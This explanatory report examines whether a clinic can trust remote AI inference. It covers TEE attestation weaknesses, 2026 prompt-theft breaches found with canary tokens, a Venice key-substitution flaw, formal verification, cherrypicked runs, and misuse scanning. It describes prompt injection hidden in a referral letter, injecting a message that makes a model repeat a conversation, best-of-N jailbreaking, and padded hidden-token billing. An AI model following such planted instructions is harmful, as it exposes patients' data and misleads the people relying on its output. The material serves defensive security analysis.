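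*Mind the Gap*, an article on the scheme by Rezabek and colleagues, describes it as combining two roots of trust, the chip maker and the data-centre operator. This makes attacks harder for a thief with a stolen key, who also needs the operator's certificate. It adds no protection against a dishonest operator, because the operator can attack its own chip and then certify it. Sakurai explicitly leaves out attackers with physical access to the organisation's machines.

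For the same reason, the clinic gains nothing by certifying its own server. It could instead place the server in somebody else's data centre and give up the right to physical access. The insurer would then need to know how the data centre enforces that, and who had the server before it arrived. A key extracted before delivery keeps working, however secure the data centre is, unless the data centre resets it. Sakurai recommends such a reset where the hardware allows it.

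### Hardware that is harder to open

Apple says it photographs the components of its Private Cloud Compute servers at high resolution before sealing them, fits a switch that detects opening, and inspects the servers again when they reach the data centre. Anyone who planted an interposer in transit would have to get it past those inspections. But users can't repeat the inspections, which protect against outsiders and individual employees more than against Apple itself.

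Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips to protect from physical attacks*, reports that AMD is building protection into the silicon for the back of the chip. This appears to concern AMD's Versal chips, which customers can reconfigure for special tasks, not its server processors. The protection wouldn't stop an interposer, because that sits outside the chip, between it and the memory. To stop the attacks in the table, a processor would have to vary its encryption with every write and verify that memory returns the latest value. Intel did this for small memories, but Chuang and colleagues consider it an open research problem for large ones and expect interposers to keep working for the foreseeable future.

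### Keeping an attacker from choosing the victim

An operator can also assume that some servers may be compromised and design the service so that an attacker can't use one to spy on a chosen person. In Apple's design, a relay run by another company hides the user's network address, and the system that assigns requests to servers doesn't know who sent them. An attacker who wanted a particular user's request would have to compromise a large share of the servers.

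Suppose that one server in 1,000 is compromised and requests go to servers at random. A particular letter reaches the bad server with a probability of 0.1%. But the clinic sends about 2,200 letters a month, and the probability that at least one of them reaches it is

$$1-0.999^{2200}\approx89\%.$$

Random routing therefore protects a chosen patient well, but over a month the clinic will probably expose a letter or two. It doesn't protect the insurer, because a clinic can forge a report on its own server without receiving anyone else's requests.

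An attacker on the network may be able to get around the routing. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on diversion attacks, which send a connection meant for a legitimate server to a compromised machine. The researchers examined seven ways of tying an attestation to an encrypted connection, and none prevented these attacks. Meta's system for AI features in WhatsApp was among those affected. Sakurai argues that a diversion is dangerous only if it leads to a machine that an attacker can physically reach, so certificates of ownership should help here as well.

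### Tests that could settle the matter

A fair test of whether attestation holds against an owner alone with the machine would give independent teams a current server, full control of its software, a few months and a small budget. They would succeed if an ordinary client accepted a report for software that the server wasn't running. TEE.fail and DDRop have in effect carried out this test on Intel's DDR5 servers, and both succeeded. The test would be worth repeating on a new processor that ensured every read from memory returned the latest data written there.

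Whether such attacks would work in a data centre depends on its guards and procedures, so laboratory tests can't settle it. An operator could hire testers, give them ordinary technicians' badges and have them try to fit harmless interposers in working racks. It could also mark a few servers as compromised and see whether the testers could steer a chosen customer's requests to them. If staff caught the testers in all 20 independent attempts to fit an interposer, the operator could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 14% of such attempts would succeed. Customers would learn more if an outside body chose the dates and published the failures.

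## Whether operators have kept their promises

Researchers carried out the attacks on TEE hardware. In the second half of 2026, thieves read prompts at several companies that run AI models. In the breaches that companies have explained, the thieves got in through a software flaw or a configuration mistake. Some of the breached companies had only promised not to keep prompts, while others also offered attestation.

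### A different secret in every prompt

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026) is a study of what happens to prompts after a customer sends them. It is by HD Moore, chief research officer at Dragos, a company that secures industrial computer systems. Between July and November 2026, Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained a web link and login details that existed nowhere else, including keys to empty accounts in Amazon's cloud. This bait, which security researchers call canary tokens, let Dragos see whenever anyone opened a link or used a key.

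Each secret went out in one request to one provider. When a stranger used a key, Dragos could trace it to its request and knew that someone along that request's path had read the prompt. If every prompt had contained the same key, a theft would have shown only that one of the services leaked.

A request can pass through an aggregator, a provider and other companies behind them, so one stolen secret isn't always enough to identify the culprit. Comparing paths helps, because if secrets sent to provider A leak whether they go directly or through an aggregator, and secrets sent through the same aggregator to provider B don't, the leak is probably at A. In the largest theft, some of the stolen secrets came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so the thief must have been copying traffic where it entered the provider's systems, not on the machine that ran the model.

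The method detects theft only when the thief uses the stolen data. Someone who collected medical letters but ignored cloud keys would have left no trace, so the study gives a minimum number of leaks, not how often they occur.

### Three break-ins, and leaks that needed none

Dragos found thefts at three providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) dates the earliest to mid-July. In the largest, the attacker took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred cloud keys, and tried some of the keys within hours. One rented server used secrets from two of the providers, so a single attacker had apparently broken into both. Dragos is almost certain that the thieves also copied real customers' requests, which went through the same systems.

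Some of the stolen requests carried a zero data retention (ZDR) setting, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). That doesn't prove that the providers broke their promise, because an intruder can copy prompts as they arrive even if the provider deletes each one as soon as it has answered.

Other leaks happened without a break-in. On one marketplace for inference, requests go to whichever seller offers the lowest price, and some sellers turned on logging and took information from the requests they received. One seller, using a Mac on a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them. The same computer was also used to test several of the planted cloud keys. One of those keys had first been sent to a different routing service, which was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without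 telling customers or mentioning the marketplace in its privacy policy.

Dragos also found that an unnamed Chinese AI lab opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. For requests marked ZDR or "no data collection", the figure was about two-thirds, so the markings evidently gave no protection. American companies that host the lab's models also passed prompts back to it.

An opened link is weaker evidence than a stolen key, because security software sometimes opens links to check whether they are dangerous. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, gave this kind of explanation on 24 November, saying that its monitoring system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. Some of the requests were marked ZDR, so even by this account the system kept parts of prompts that customers had asked not to be kept.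 MiniMax says it has switched the system off on the paths it has confirmed, deleted the stored links and found no sign that other content reached third parties.

A scanner doesn't explain everything Dragos saw. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, someone posted its link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, the link was opened on three desktops and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it had access to a stored copy of the prompt.

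In another case, Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, disclosed that its supplier Fireworks AI had kept data despite a contractual commitment to zero data retention (ZDR), according to *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026). *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists Notion, Cursor and Uber among the companies affected by a breach at Fireworks. Retention makes a breach worse because a thief can take old prompts as well as those arriving during the break-in.

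### What OpenRouter did

The aggregator OpenRouter responded on 22 November. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), it said that it had removed three providers, withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints and notified all customers who might be affected. It found no breach of its own systems. The 125 endpoints include some that it removed as a precaution, so 125 isn't a count of broken promises.

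OpenRouter also plans to run tests like Dragos's continuously, look for providers that forward requests to third parties, and require evidence before it restores ZDR status. These safeguards are better than a promise alone. A provider that knows any prompt might be a test has more reason to protect all of them, and it can't easily treat the tests differently because they look like ordinary prompts containing secrets. The tests could still miss a provider that keeps the prompts but never opens the links in them.

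As of 1 December, OpenRouter hadn't named the three providers. Customers can ask it to use only zero-data-retention (ZDR) endpoints, but by default it allows providers that may store data. If the clinic uses an aggregator, it should change that setting, though the setting only filters providers by what they have promised.

### Phala: a protected machine in bypass mode

Phala was apparently one of the three removed providers, according to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026). This is surprising because Phala runs models only in TEEs. OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, most of Phala's traffic, but sent nothing after 11 November.

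The breached server handled real customer requests but was still running in a developer bypass mode, which lets programmers test software without all its protections. The attacker also had to break into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. Miller concludes that a properly used TEE should have stopped the attack.

A careful client could have seen signs of trouble. In August, Juraj Bednar (2026) published an audit of the route that the reseller Venice uses through Phala. On this route, the client encrypts its prompt to a gateway inside a TEE. The gateway then checks the attestation of the GPU machine and forwards the prompt to it. The client doesn't have to check that machine itself because it has already verified the gateway code that does so.

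But Bednar found that the gateway didn't enforce the result. If the second machine failed the check, the gateway recorded the failure in a receipt and sent the prompt anyway, so a client that read its receipts could detect the failure only after the prompt had gone. The software had an option to refuse such machines, but Venice's API rejected requests that tried to turn it on. This may not be the setting behind the November breach, but the lack of enforcement would have been reason enough to keep medical letters away from the service.

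A clinic that reached Phala through OpenRouter in the ordinary way had even less evidence to rely on. Every company on such a route can read the whole prompt, so the letter was exposed before it reached a TEE.

Phala had already had a serious incident in June, in its business renting protected machines to customers who run their own software. Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) describes a flaw in the interface for managing these machines. Some functions looked up a machine by its ID without checking that the person changing it owned it. An attacker used this flaw to replace the start-up script on about 100 machines. The new script ran inside the TEE with full privileges and sent the machines' passwords and keys to the attacker's server.

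The hardware and the attestation system worked throughout. The attack lasted about a day, and a customer noticed it before Phala did. If the measurements covered the start-up script, anyone who compared them after the restart would have seen a change. That check would have protected people about to send data to the machine, but not the secrets already stored there.

### NEAR AI: the approved program had a hole in it

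At NEAR AI, another company that offers attested inference, the attacker got inside a machine that was running the approved software. NEAR AI used SGLang, an open-source inference engine with an administrative function for loading new weights. Data sent to this function could run as code. An administrator's password is supposed to protect it, but Miller found that NEAR AI had never set one in its configuration files. The only barrier was NEAR AI's proxy, which filtered incoming requests, and a second flaw let an outside request through.

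Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker used the two flaws together to run code on an inference server. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that on 8 November the attacker could have watched the server process requests, including confidential ones. From that server, the attacker reached other systems and downloaded account details of about 100 users. The attacker also accessed 18 AI agents on an older system without a TEE and retrieved data including their chat histories. NEAR AI found no sign that the attacker had opened stored conversations in its chat service.

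A client couldn't have detected this through attestation, because the machine had loaded exactly the software that NEAR AI had published. The attacker's code arrived later, through that software.

Anyone who read the public configuration files could see that the password was missing. teemoon, a company that makes an Android app for NEAR AI, has reviewed every version of NEAR AI's software since July. In August it reported that SGLang's control functions required no password, and in September it added that only the proxy blocked outside access to them. It missed that one of the functions could run code and that the proxy had a flaw. A very cautious client could have stopped using the service in August because of the missing password, but to predict the actual attack, it would have had to find both things teemoon missed.

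### Venice: the key for the answer

Venice resells inference from NEAR AI and Phala. In its end-to-end encrypted mode, Venice is supposed to relay only text it can't read. In November, a researcher known as KTibow reported a design flaw, not an observed theft.

The TEE needs the client's public key to encrypt the answer. Let the client's private key be $c$ and its public key $cG$, with $G$ as in the handshake for web proofs. For each piece of the answer, the TEE picks a random number $e$, sends $eG$ along with the text, and derives the encryption key from

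$$e(cG)=c(eG).$$

The TEE can compute the left side and the client the right side, while someone who sees only $cG$ and $eG$ can compute neither.

In Venice's programming guide, *TEE & E2EE Models*, the client sends $cG$ in a header, a labelled line that travels with the request but outside the encryption. Miller reports that Venice's server rewrites this header on every request. A dishonest employee or an intruder on the server could replace $cG$ with $aG$, where $a$ is their own private key. The TEE would then derive the encryption key from $e(aG)=a(eG)$, which the attacker can compute. The attacker could read the clinic's summary, then re-encrypt it with the clinic's real key and send it on, and the clinic would decrypt it as usual without noticing.

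The user's messages were also at risk. The client encrypts each message separately, with a public key that anyone can use. KTibow pointed out that Venice or Phala could therefore add a message telling the model to repeat the conversation so far. If the company also put its own key in the header, the reply would be encrypted to that key, and the company could read the whole conversation. One remedy would be to encrypt the conversation and the reply key together, so that nobody in between could change one without the other.

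Even a client that checked the attestation perfectly would have been exposed, because the machine was genuine and the flaw was in the messages going in and out. An expert could have seen from Venice's guide that the reply key was sent in a header, but none of the four volunteer reviews of this code since March, including one by Miller and two by Bednar, had reported the flaw.

Venice's sample code accepts the attestation if Venice's server reports that it is valid, the nonce matches and the reply contains a key. It doesn't check Intel's signature, although the guide recommends that check for real use. A program copied from the example therefore relies on Venice to report honestly, which the system was meant to make unnecessary. Venice's TEE mode, which lacks end-to-end encryption, also sends the prompt to Venice in readable form, although the guide's example of this mode uses a model whose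 name begins with "e2ee", the usual abbreviation for end-to-end encryption.

### What the volunteers could and couldn't do

The volunteers found a lot. Besides the unenforced check, Bednar's August audit of the route through Phala listed these gaps:

- The start-up script could install a key for remote login with full control. Whether it had done so was an encrypted setting that the attestation didn't reveal.
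- Nobody had measured the software on the GPU machine, so it could have written prompts to a log.
- The gateway built its program at start-up from attested source code but with the help of unmeasured stored files, so the attestation identified the recipe and not the finished program.
- The operating system was an unpublished development version with remote login enabled.
- The gateway didn't publish the nonce it had sent to the GPU machine, so an outsider couldn't rule out a replayed report.

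Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had also reported that Phala's production traffic was passing through software in a development bypass mode. The warnings were public before November, but no client software was set up to act on them.

The audits were less reliable when they gave reassurance. Bednar concluded in August that Venice "genuinely cannot read your prompts" and that the remaining danger lay with Phala. KTibow's finding contradicts this. Bednar had carefully traced how the prompt reached the model, but the weakness was in the key used for the response.

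Professional reviewers find such problems too, and companies pay them to look. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues in Meta's attested system, eight of them severe. In one, the system read configuration files after taking its measurement, so a malicious insider could have used them to load extra code without changing the attestation. Apple's bounty programme paid a researcher $150,000 for a flaw in Private Cloud Compute, according to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026).

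The smaller services get much less paid outside review. Miller knows of one professional audit, done in 2025, of dstack, the software underneath NEAR AI's and Phala's systems. He knows of no bug bounty that covers any of these private inference providers. Volunteers who review the code choose what to read and when to stop, and nobody has to tell them when a fix is ready.

### Does open evidence help if the code keeps changing?

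NEAR AI argues in its defence that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host, but not from flaws in the program itself. It points out that its code and configurations remain public, so anyone can verify what runs. Miller likewise says NEAR AI's TEE did its job. On this view, the incidents show a need for better software, and outsiders found many of the faults through the openness that attestation encourages.

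This argument has some merit. Outsiders can read both the NEAR AI configuration that lacked a password and the change NEAR AI made afterwards. They can't check MiniMax's account in the same way, so its customers have to trust that it deleted the links. The thief at NEAR AI also needed two flaws, whereas an administrator at an ordinary provider doesn't need any.

But the clinic is buying confidentiality, which it loses if an attacker reads the letter through a flaw in SGLang. The critics object that users can't realistically audit software that changes all the time. Between July and November, teemoon had dozens of versions to review, more than one a week, and each could have introduced a new flaw. Kang adds that a manual audit can find bugs but can hardly cover everything a program might do. In an earlier audit of six TEE systems for inference, Kang and colleagues found nine recurring kinds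 of failure. Verification could succeed even when the model was wrong, nobody had checked the generation settings, or there was no evidence that the CPU and GPU had worked on the same request.

For a clinic, the critics have the stronger argument. The clinic would need someone to review each version before its software accepted the new measurements, and to block the version if the review found something serious. teemoon had publicly warned about the password more than two months before the attack. If client apps had refused to connect until NEAR AI set a password, the attack through that function would have failed.

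These cases don't show that attested services leak more than others. Miller notes that TEE providers carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic but apparently account for one of the three removals. Traffic is a poor basis for that comparison because each removal counts one provider, whatever its size. Three removals are also too few to give a useful rate.

### Proving that the software keeps nothing

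If people can't reread the code for every release, a computer might check a proof about it instead. Kang's Confine project, published in December 2026, applies formal verification to ZDR. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property for every input and execution the proof covers. Unlike an inference proof, which concerns one answer, this proof concerns the program itself. Attestation then shows the client that the machine has loaded that program.

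Confine consists of two systems with different aims:

| | Verity | Bastion |
|---|---|---|
| Program | A new inference service, designed for verification | The executable compiled from llama2.c, an existing inference program, without changes |
| Model | Qwen3-0.6B | Any weights in the layout of Llama-2-7B |
| Proven about answers | A successful answer depends only on the current request and the approved model, and goes back through that client's encrypted channel | The program can write output only to one designated pipe, a channel to another program |
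| Proven about stored data | Controls on how the service starts worker processes and reuses private memory | The program can't create, change or delete files |

Verity's property matters because a model keeps intermediate results in memory while it writes. Suppose that a server summarises one patient's letter and then reuses the same memory for another clinic's request. A bug could let leftovers from the first letter influence the second answer, even if the program never touches memory outside its own area. Let $R(x,W,h)$ be a successful answer to request $x$ from a model with weights $W$, when earlier requests have left $h$ in memory. The proof has to establish that

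$$R(x,W,h)=R(x,W,h')$$

for any two histories $h$ and $h'$. If changing the history never changes the answer, the answer can't reveal anything about earlier patients.

Bastion's proof covers a program whose developers didn't write it with verification in mind, which makes the approach more promising for existing software. But Bastion's guarantee still holds if the program at the other end of the pipe stores the answers, so the client needs separate evidence about that program.

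Verity's guarantee about the client's encrypted channel addresses the kind of fault KTibow found at Venice. A comparable proof for NEAR AI's engine could have exposed the function that let outsiders run code. But neither system covers SGLang, and Qwen3-0.6B is about a fiftieth the size of the clinic's Gemma 4 31B. Extending the proofs to an engine that serves many users at once on several GPUs would take much more work.

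Formal verification would have helped with a server in bypass mode only if the client, or a gateway acting for it, had refused to send the prompt there. The client still has to check that the attested program is the one the proof covers, and a forged attestation would defeat that check.

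## What a valid proof leaves to the operator

Suppose the inference proof has no bugs, nobody has opened the server, the notary is honest, and the clinic's software refuses any machine that fails a check. The insurer then has solid evidence that Gemma 4 31B turned a particular letter into a particular summary. But whoever runs the model still decides what to put in the prompt and how often to run it, so they have a good deal of room to get the answer they prefer.

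### Choosing among runs

At temperatures above zero, the same letter can give a different summary each time. Suppose the model mentions the heart operation in 90% of runs, and the clinic would prefer a summary that doesn't. If it runs the letter 20 times, the chance of getting at least one such summary is

$$1-0.9^{20}\approx88\%.$$

A clinic can run a model 20 times, file the summary it likes with a genuine proof, and delete the others. At 5,000 tokens a run and $1 per million tokens, all 20 runs cost ten cents. Grigor and colleagues call this selection "cherrypicking", and their framework doesn't prevent it, because it only shows that each output is genuine.

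A clinic can send the same letter to a model 20 times and keep the best summary, whether it runs the model on its own server or uses a remote API and notarises every call. This does no harm if the clinic only wants a good draft for its own use, but it matters when an insurer takes the summary as what the model would normally write.

A fixed seed makes a run repeatable, but a clinic that picks the seed can try 20 and keep the summary it prefers, so the seed has to come from somewhere else. For example, the clinic could send the insurer a hash of the letter and the full prompt, and both could agree to use the next number from a public source of random numbers as the seed. The hash has to include the prompt because even a small change in wording can change the summary. The clinic must also be limited to one hash per letter, or it could register the same letter again to get a different seed.

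A remote operator with an interest in the answer could choose among runs too. In FlashProve-Next, the client and the operator each contribute a nonce, and the client's stops the operator from replaying an old answer. But Song accepts that an operator could try many of its own nonces until it gets an output it likes. The operator could rule this out by sending a hash of its nonce before it sees the client's. If the seed depends on both nonces, the operator can then no longer steer the result, though it can still refuse to answer.

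A complete log would show the insurer all 20 runs. If each entry has a number and the hash of the entry before it, the clinic can't delete one from the middle unnoticed. Making sure that every run enters the log is harder. Anyone can download Gemma, so the clinic could try runs on a second computer and log only the run it wants. Those trial runs are of little use if the clinic can't predict the seed for the logged run.

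Because the weights are public, the insurer can also run the model itself and test statistically whether the clinic has been choosing among several outputs. Suppose it draws 50 of the clinic's letters at random, each containing an inconvenient fact that the model omits in 10% of the insurer's test runs. An honest clinic would have filed about five summaries without the fact, while a clinic that ran the model up to 20 times per letter to get an omission would have filed about 44. The test can't show that any single summary was selected, since an honest clinic's summary also omits the fact one time in ten.

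### When no answer comes

A proof system cannot force the host to produce a proof. Grigor and colleagues' guarantees cover only what the host eventually delivers. If an insurer asks a clinic for a proof that would embarrass the clinic, the clinic can say that its disk failed.

Running the model locally protects the clinic from an operator that withholds answers, but it doesn't help the insurer, which still depends on the clinic. A remote service can also slow down or refuse the clinic's requests. Keeping a second supplier ready limits the damage, but it means showing the letters to another company.

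The remedy for a missing proof is mostly contractual. The insurer and the clinic can agree on a deadline, after which a missing proof counts against the clinic. This is fair only if honest parties rarely fail to produce one. Song's target is for an honest service to fail on at most one response in about a million, so technical failure would be a poor excuse. Song's design also assumes published refusal rules and deadlines, and a public log of outages. An operator that blames an outage would then have to point to one that other customers also noticed.

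A host can also change what an agent does by delaying its data. If the host holds back market prices for a minute, a trading agent could buy on old information, even though every price and every decision is authentic. Grigor and colleagues therefore distinguish between authenticating an agent's outputs and making the agent independent of its host, and they achieve only the first. Trusted timestamps on each piece of data would let the agent reject prices that are too old.

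### What the letter leaves out

An inference proof covers the text the model received. If the referring doctor forgot to mention the heart operation, the model will summarise an incomplete letter correctly and the proof will be valid. The clinic could also delete the sentence from the letter before giving it to the model. The summary would still be genuine, because the staff would have tampered with the input instead of the output.

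This gap is the same on a local server and behind an API. The insurer can narrow it by getting the original letter from the referring doctor and comparing its hash with the one in the proof. A digital signature from the doctor would make this check routine, but it would show only who wrote the letter, and the doctor may have been mistaken.

An agent's inputs include results from searches, databases and other tools. A web proof can show which server supplied a result, but Song explicitly says that a proof does not cover whether tool outputs are true.

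A document may also contain instructions. Someone could add a line in tiny print to a referral letter telling the model to ignore earlier operations. Zhou and colleagues point out that current models have no enforced boundary between a developer's instructions, a user's text and third-party material, since all of it reaches the model as one sequence of tokens. If the model follows the line, it has still computed its answer correctly from the letter it received. The insurer could find the cause by reading the letter if the clinic discloses it, but a proof that hides the letter to protect the patient would also hide the instruction.

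### Instructions and reasoning the customer can't see

On the clinic's own server, the technician wrote the system prompt and can read any reasoning the model produces. Behind an API, the operator may add its own instructions and hide the reasoning. A web proof doesn't cover the added instructions or the hidden reasoning, because it records only the data sent over the connection.

In FlashProve-Next, the operator's commitment includes the hidden prompts. Each proof therefore shows that the response came from the committed configuration, through hidden reasoning that the same model generated, without revealing the text of the prompts or the reasoning. To change the hidden prompts, the operator must publish a new commitment, so customers know that something has changed.

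A valid proof shows that the hidden instructions are the same as last week's, but not what they contain. If they tell the model to save space by leaving out old procedures, every summary may omit a patient's heart operation and still come with a valid proof. The same is true of a secret system prompt inside an attested program. To close this gap, the operator has to publish the prompt or let an independent auditor read it and check it against the commitment.

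Some of what a customer sees may still fall outside the proof. Many services show a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself, and a different model may write that summary. The first version of FlashProve-Next doesn't cover these summaries, and the operator would need a second commitment for the second model. It also doesn't cover sampling settings that the user chooses. Song also excludes the case where the committed model deliberately cuts its own reasoning short, because the model did stop there and the computation contains no error.

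### Paying for hidden tokens

Hidden reasoning can make up most of the bill. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) describes an API call with 326 tokens of answer and 2,624 tokens of reasoning. OpenAI and Google both charge for reasoning as output, so the customer could read only about a ninth of the output it paid for. A clinic that runs its own model can count the tokens itself and isn't billed for them.

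*CoIn* (2025) describes how to check the count of hidden tokens without revealing their text. The operator converts each hidden token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token, and puts the embeddings into Merkle trees, which let an auditor check a few of them without seeing the rest. In a tree with 256 embeddings, the auditor can check one using eight hashes. An operator who bills for 2,624 hidden tokens therefore needs 2,624 embeddings in its trees, and can't add more once the audit starts.

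The operator could still fill the trees with junk, so CoIn adds a second check. A small neural network called a matching head scores how well the sampled embeddings fit with one another and with the answer. Unrelated filler should score badly. CoIn's best reported detection rate for inflated counts is 94.7%.

The figure also depends on how the operator cheats. The padding attack by Hoque and colleagues got past the matching head because repeated reasoning fits the answer, and text can be relevant even if the model didn't generate it for this request.

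*Predictive Auditing* proposes that an auditor instead estimate how long the reasoning should have been and compare that with the length billed. This probably works better against heavy padding than against padding of 10%, because the length of a model's reasoning may vary widely between runs.

Checking the generation is more reliable. A full inference proof that included the reasoning would expose pasted copies, because the sampling rule wouldn't have produced them, though Song's spot checks could miss a small amount of padding. An attested server could count the tokens inside the TEE and sign the total. Neither method helps if the operator secretly instructs the model to reason at great length, because the model really does generate every billed token. A fixed price per summary would remove the operator's reason to do that.

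Researchers have done fairly little work on such problems. Zhou and colleagues classified 120 studies of hosted models by security goal. Service integrity (which includes correct billing), availability and cost, and accountability together accounted for 13.3%. They also compared seven groups of standards and regulations and found that none covered service integrity from the customer's side.

### Looking for misuse in private prompts

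Operators want to know if someone is using their models to plan a cyberattack or develop a biological weapon. They can scan each request and discard it at once, but some misuse is visible only across many requests. Best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, is much the same trick as the clinic's 20 runs, but used against the operator. A user sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that the model will answer one.

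For this reason, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for its most capable models on June 9, 2026, including for business customers who previously had zero data retention (ZDR). According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, staff can't read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled route, for instance after an automated system flags it, and a log they can't alter records each access.

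Many regulated businesses found retention hard to accept. OpenAI previewed an alternative, Private Safety Processing, on August 19, 2026. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes Anthropic's alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which Anthropic developed with more than 100 customers. In both, the operator's software searches for patterns across requests while the customer keeps control of the stored text.

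| | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text is stored | On infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing storage of its own, encrypted with the customer's keys | In the customer's own cloud account, if the customer chooses this option |
| What reads all of it | OpenAI's automated systems | Anthropic's automated systems, over a rolling window of recent traffic |
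| What the customer receives | Full alerts | The flags, for its own staff to review |
| What the operator's staff receive | The type and severity of the suspected misuse, but no text | No human review by Anthropic is necessary if the customer chooses fully automated review |
| Stated exception | OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review | Anthropic may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years |

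The two companies differ most in who acts on a flag. OpenAI receives a signal and can use it to decide whether to act against the account. If it wrongly flags one of the clinic's letters, the clinic may have to share that letter to win an appeal. Anthropic sends the flag to the customer, who investigates. That suits a bank with a security department better than a clinic with one technician. It also works well against a thief using the customer's stolen password, but if the customer is the attacker, Anthropic needs its own signal before it can respond.

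Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists the exception for Anthropic under a heading that applies regardless of arrangement. The exception is hard to reconcile with the announcement, in which flagged material stays with the customer, so a clinic should settle in its contract which rule applies. The clinic also has to separately switch on customer-owned storage, its own encryption keys and fully automated review. Under the EFS version of ZDR, it can't submit letters in batches for later processing.

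Customer-held keys protect the text in storage, but the scanner has to read it unencrypted, so customers still depend on the operator's description of what the scanner does with the text. In *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI promises that its systems can discard the data after analysis and keep only narrowly defined signals about abuse. Running the scanner in a TEE would let customers check such a promise. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that attestation and confidential computing can support both privacy and strong safeguards against misuse.

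Even an attested scanner that sends only small signals can reveal private information. With 20 categories and five severity levels, a signal has 100 possible values, far too few to convey a referral letter. But if the operator can add a category for letters that mention a particular person, it can learn which of the clinic's letters do. Customers would need to know what the scanner looks for and when that changes. Publishing the rules would help people evade them, so having an outside auditor read them in confidence seems the best compromise.

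This issue arises mainly with remote services. A clinic that runs Gemma on its own server has no operator scanning its letters, but it also has nobody to warn it if an intruder uses the server to write malware.

### The right model can still be wrong

Even if the insurer closes all these gaps, the summary is still wrong. The insurer would know that Gemma 4 31B received the complete, original letter with harmless instructions and a seed that the clinic couldn't choose, that nobody at the clinic edited anything, and that the model itself left out the heart operation.

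Proving which model ran, whether on a local server or behind an API, is not evidence that the model is accurate, honest or safe. Only tests of the model's work can provide that evidence. If doctors compared 300 randomly chosen summaries with the original letters and found no serious omissions, the clinic could say with 95% confidence that the model makes serious omissions in less than about 1% of summaries of similar letters, but the test wouldn't rule out a backdoor.

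Proof of identity makes such a test more useful. The result applies to next month's summaries only if the clinic is still using the same weights, precision and instructions, which a proof or a suitable attestation can show. But at 2,200 letters a month, an error rate just below 1% could mean about 20 serious omissions, so a doctor should compare each summary with its letter before anyone relies on it.
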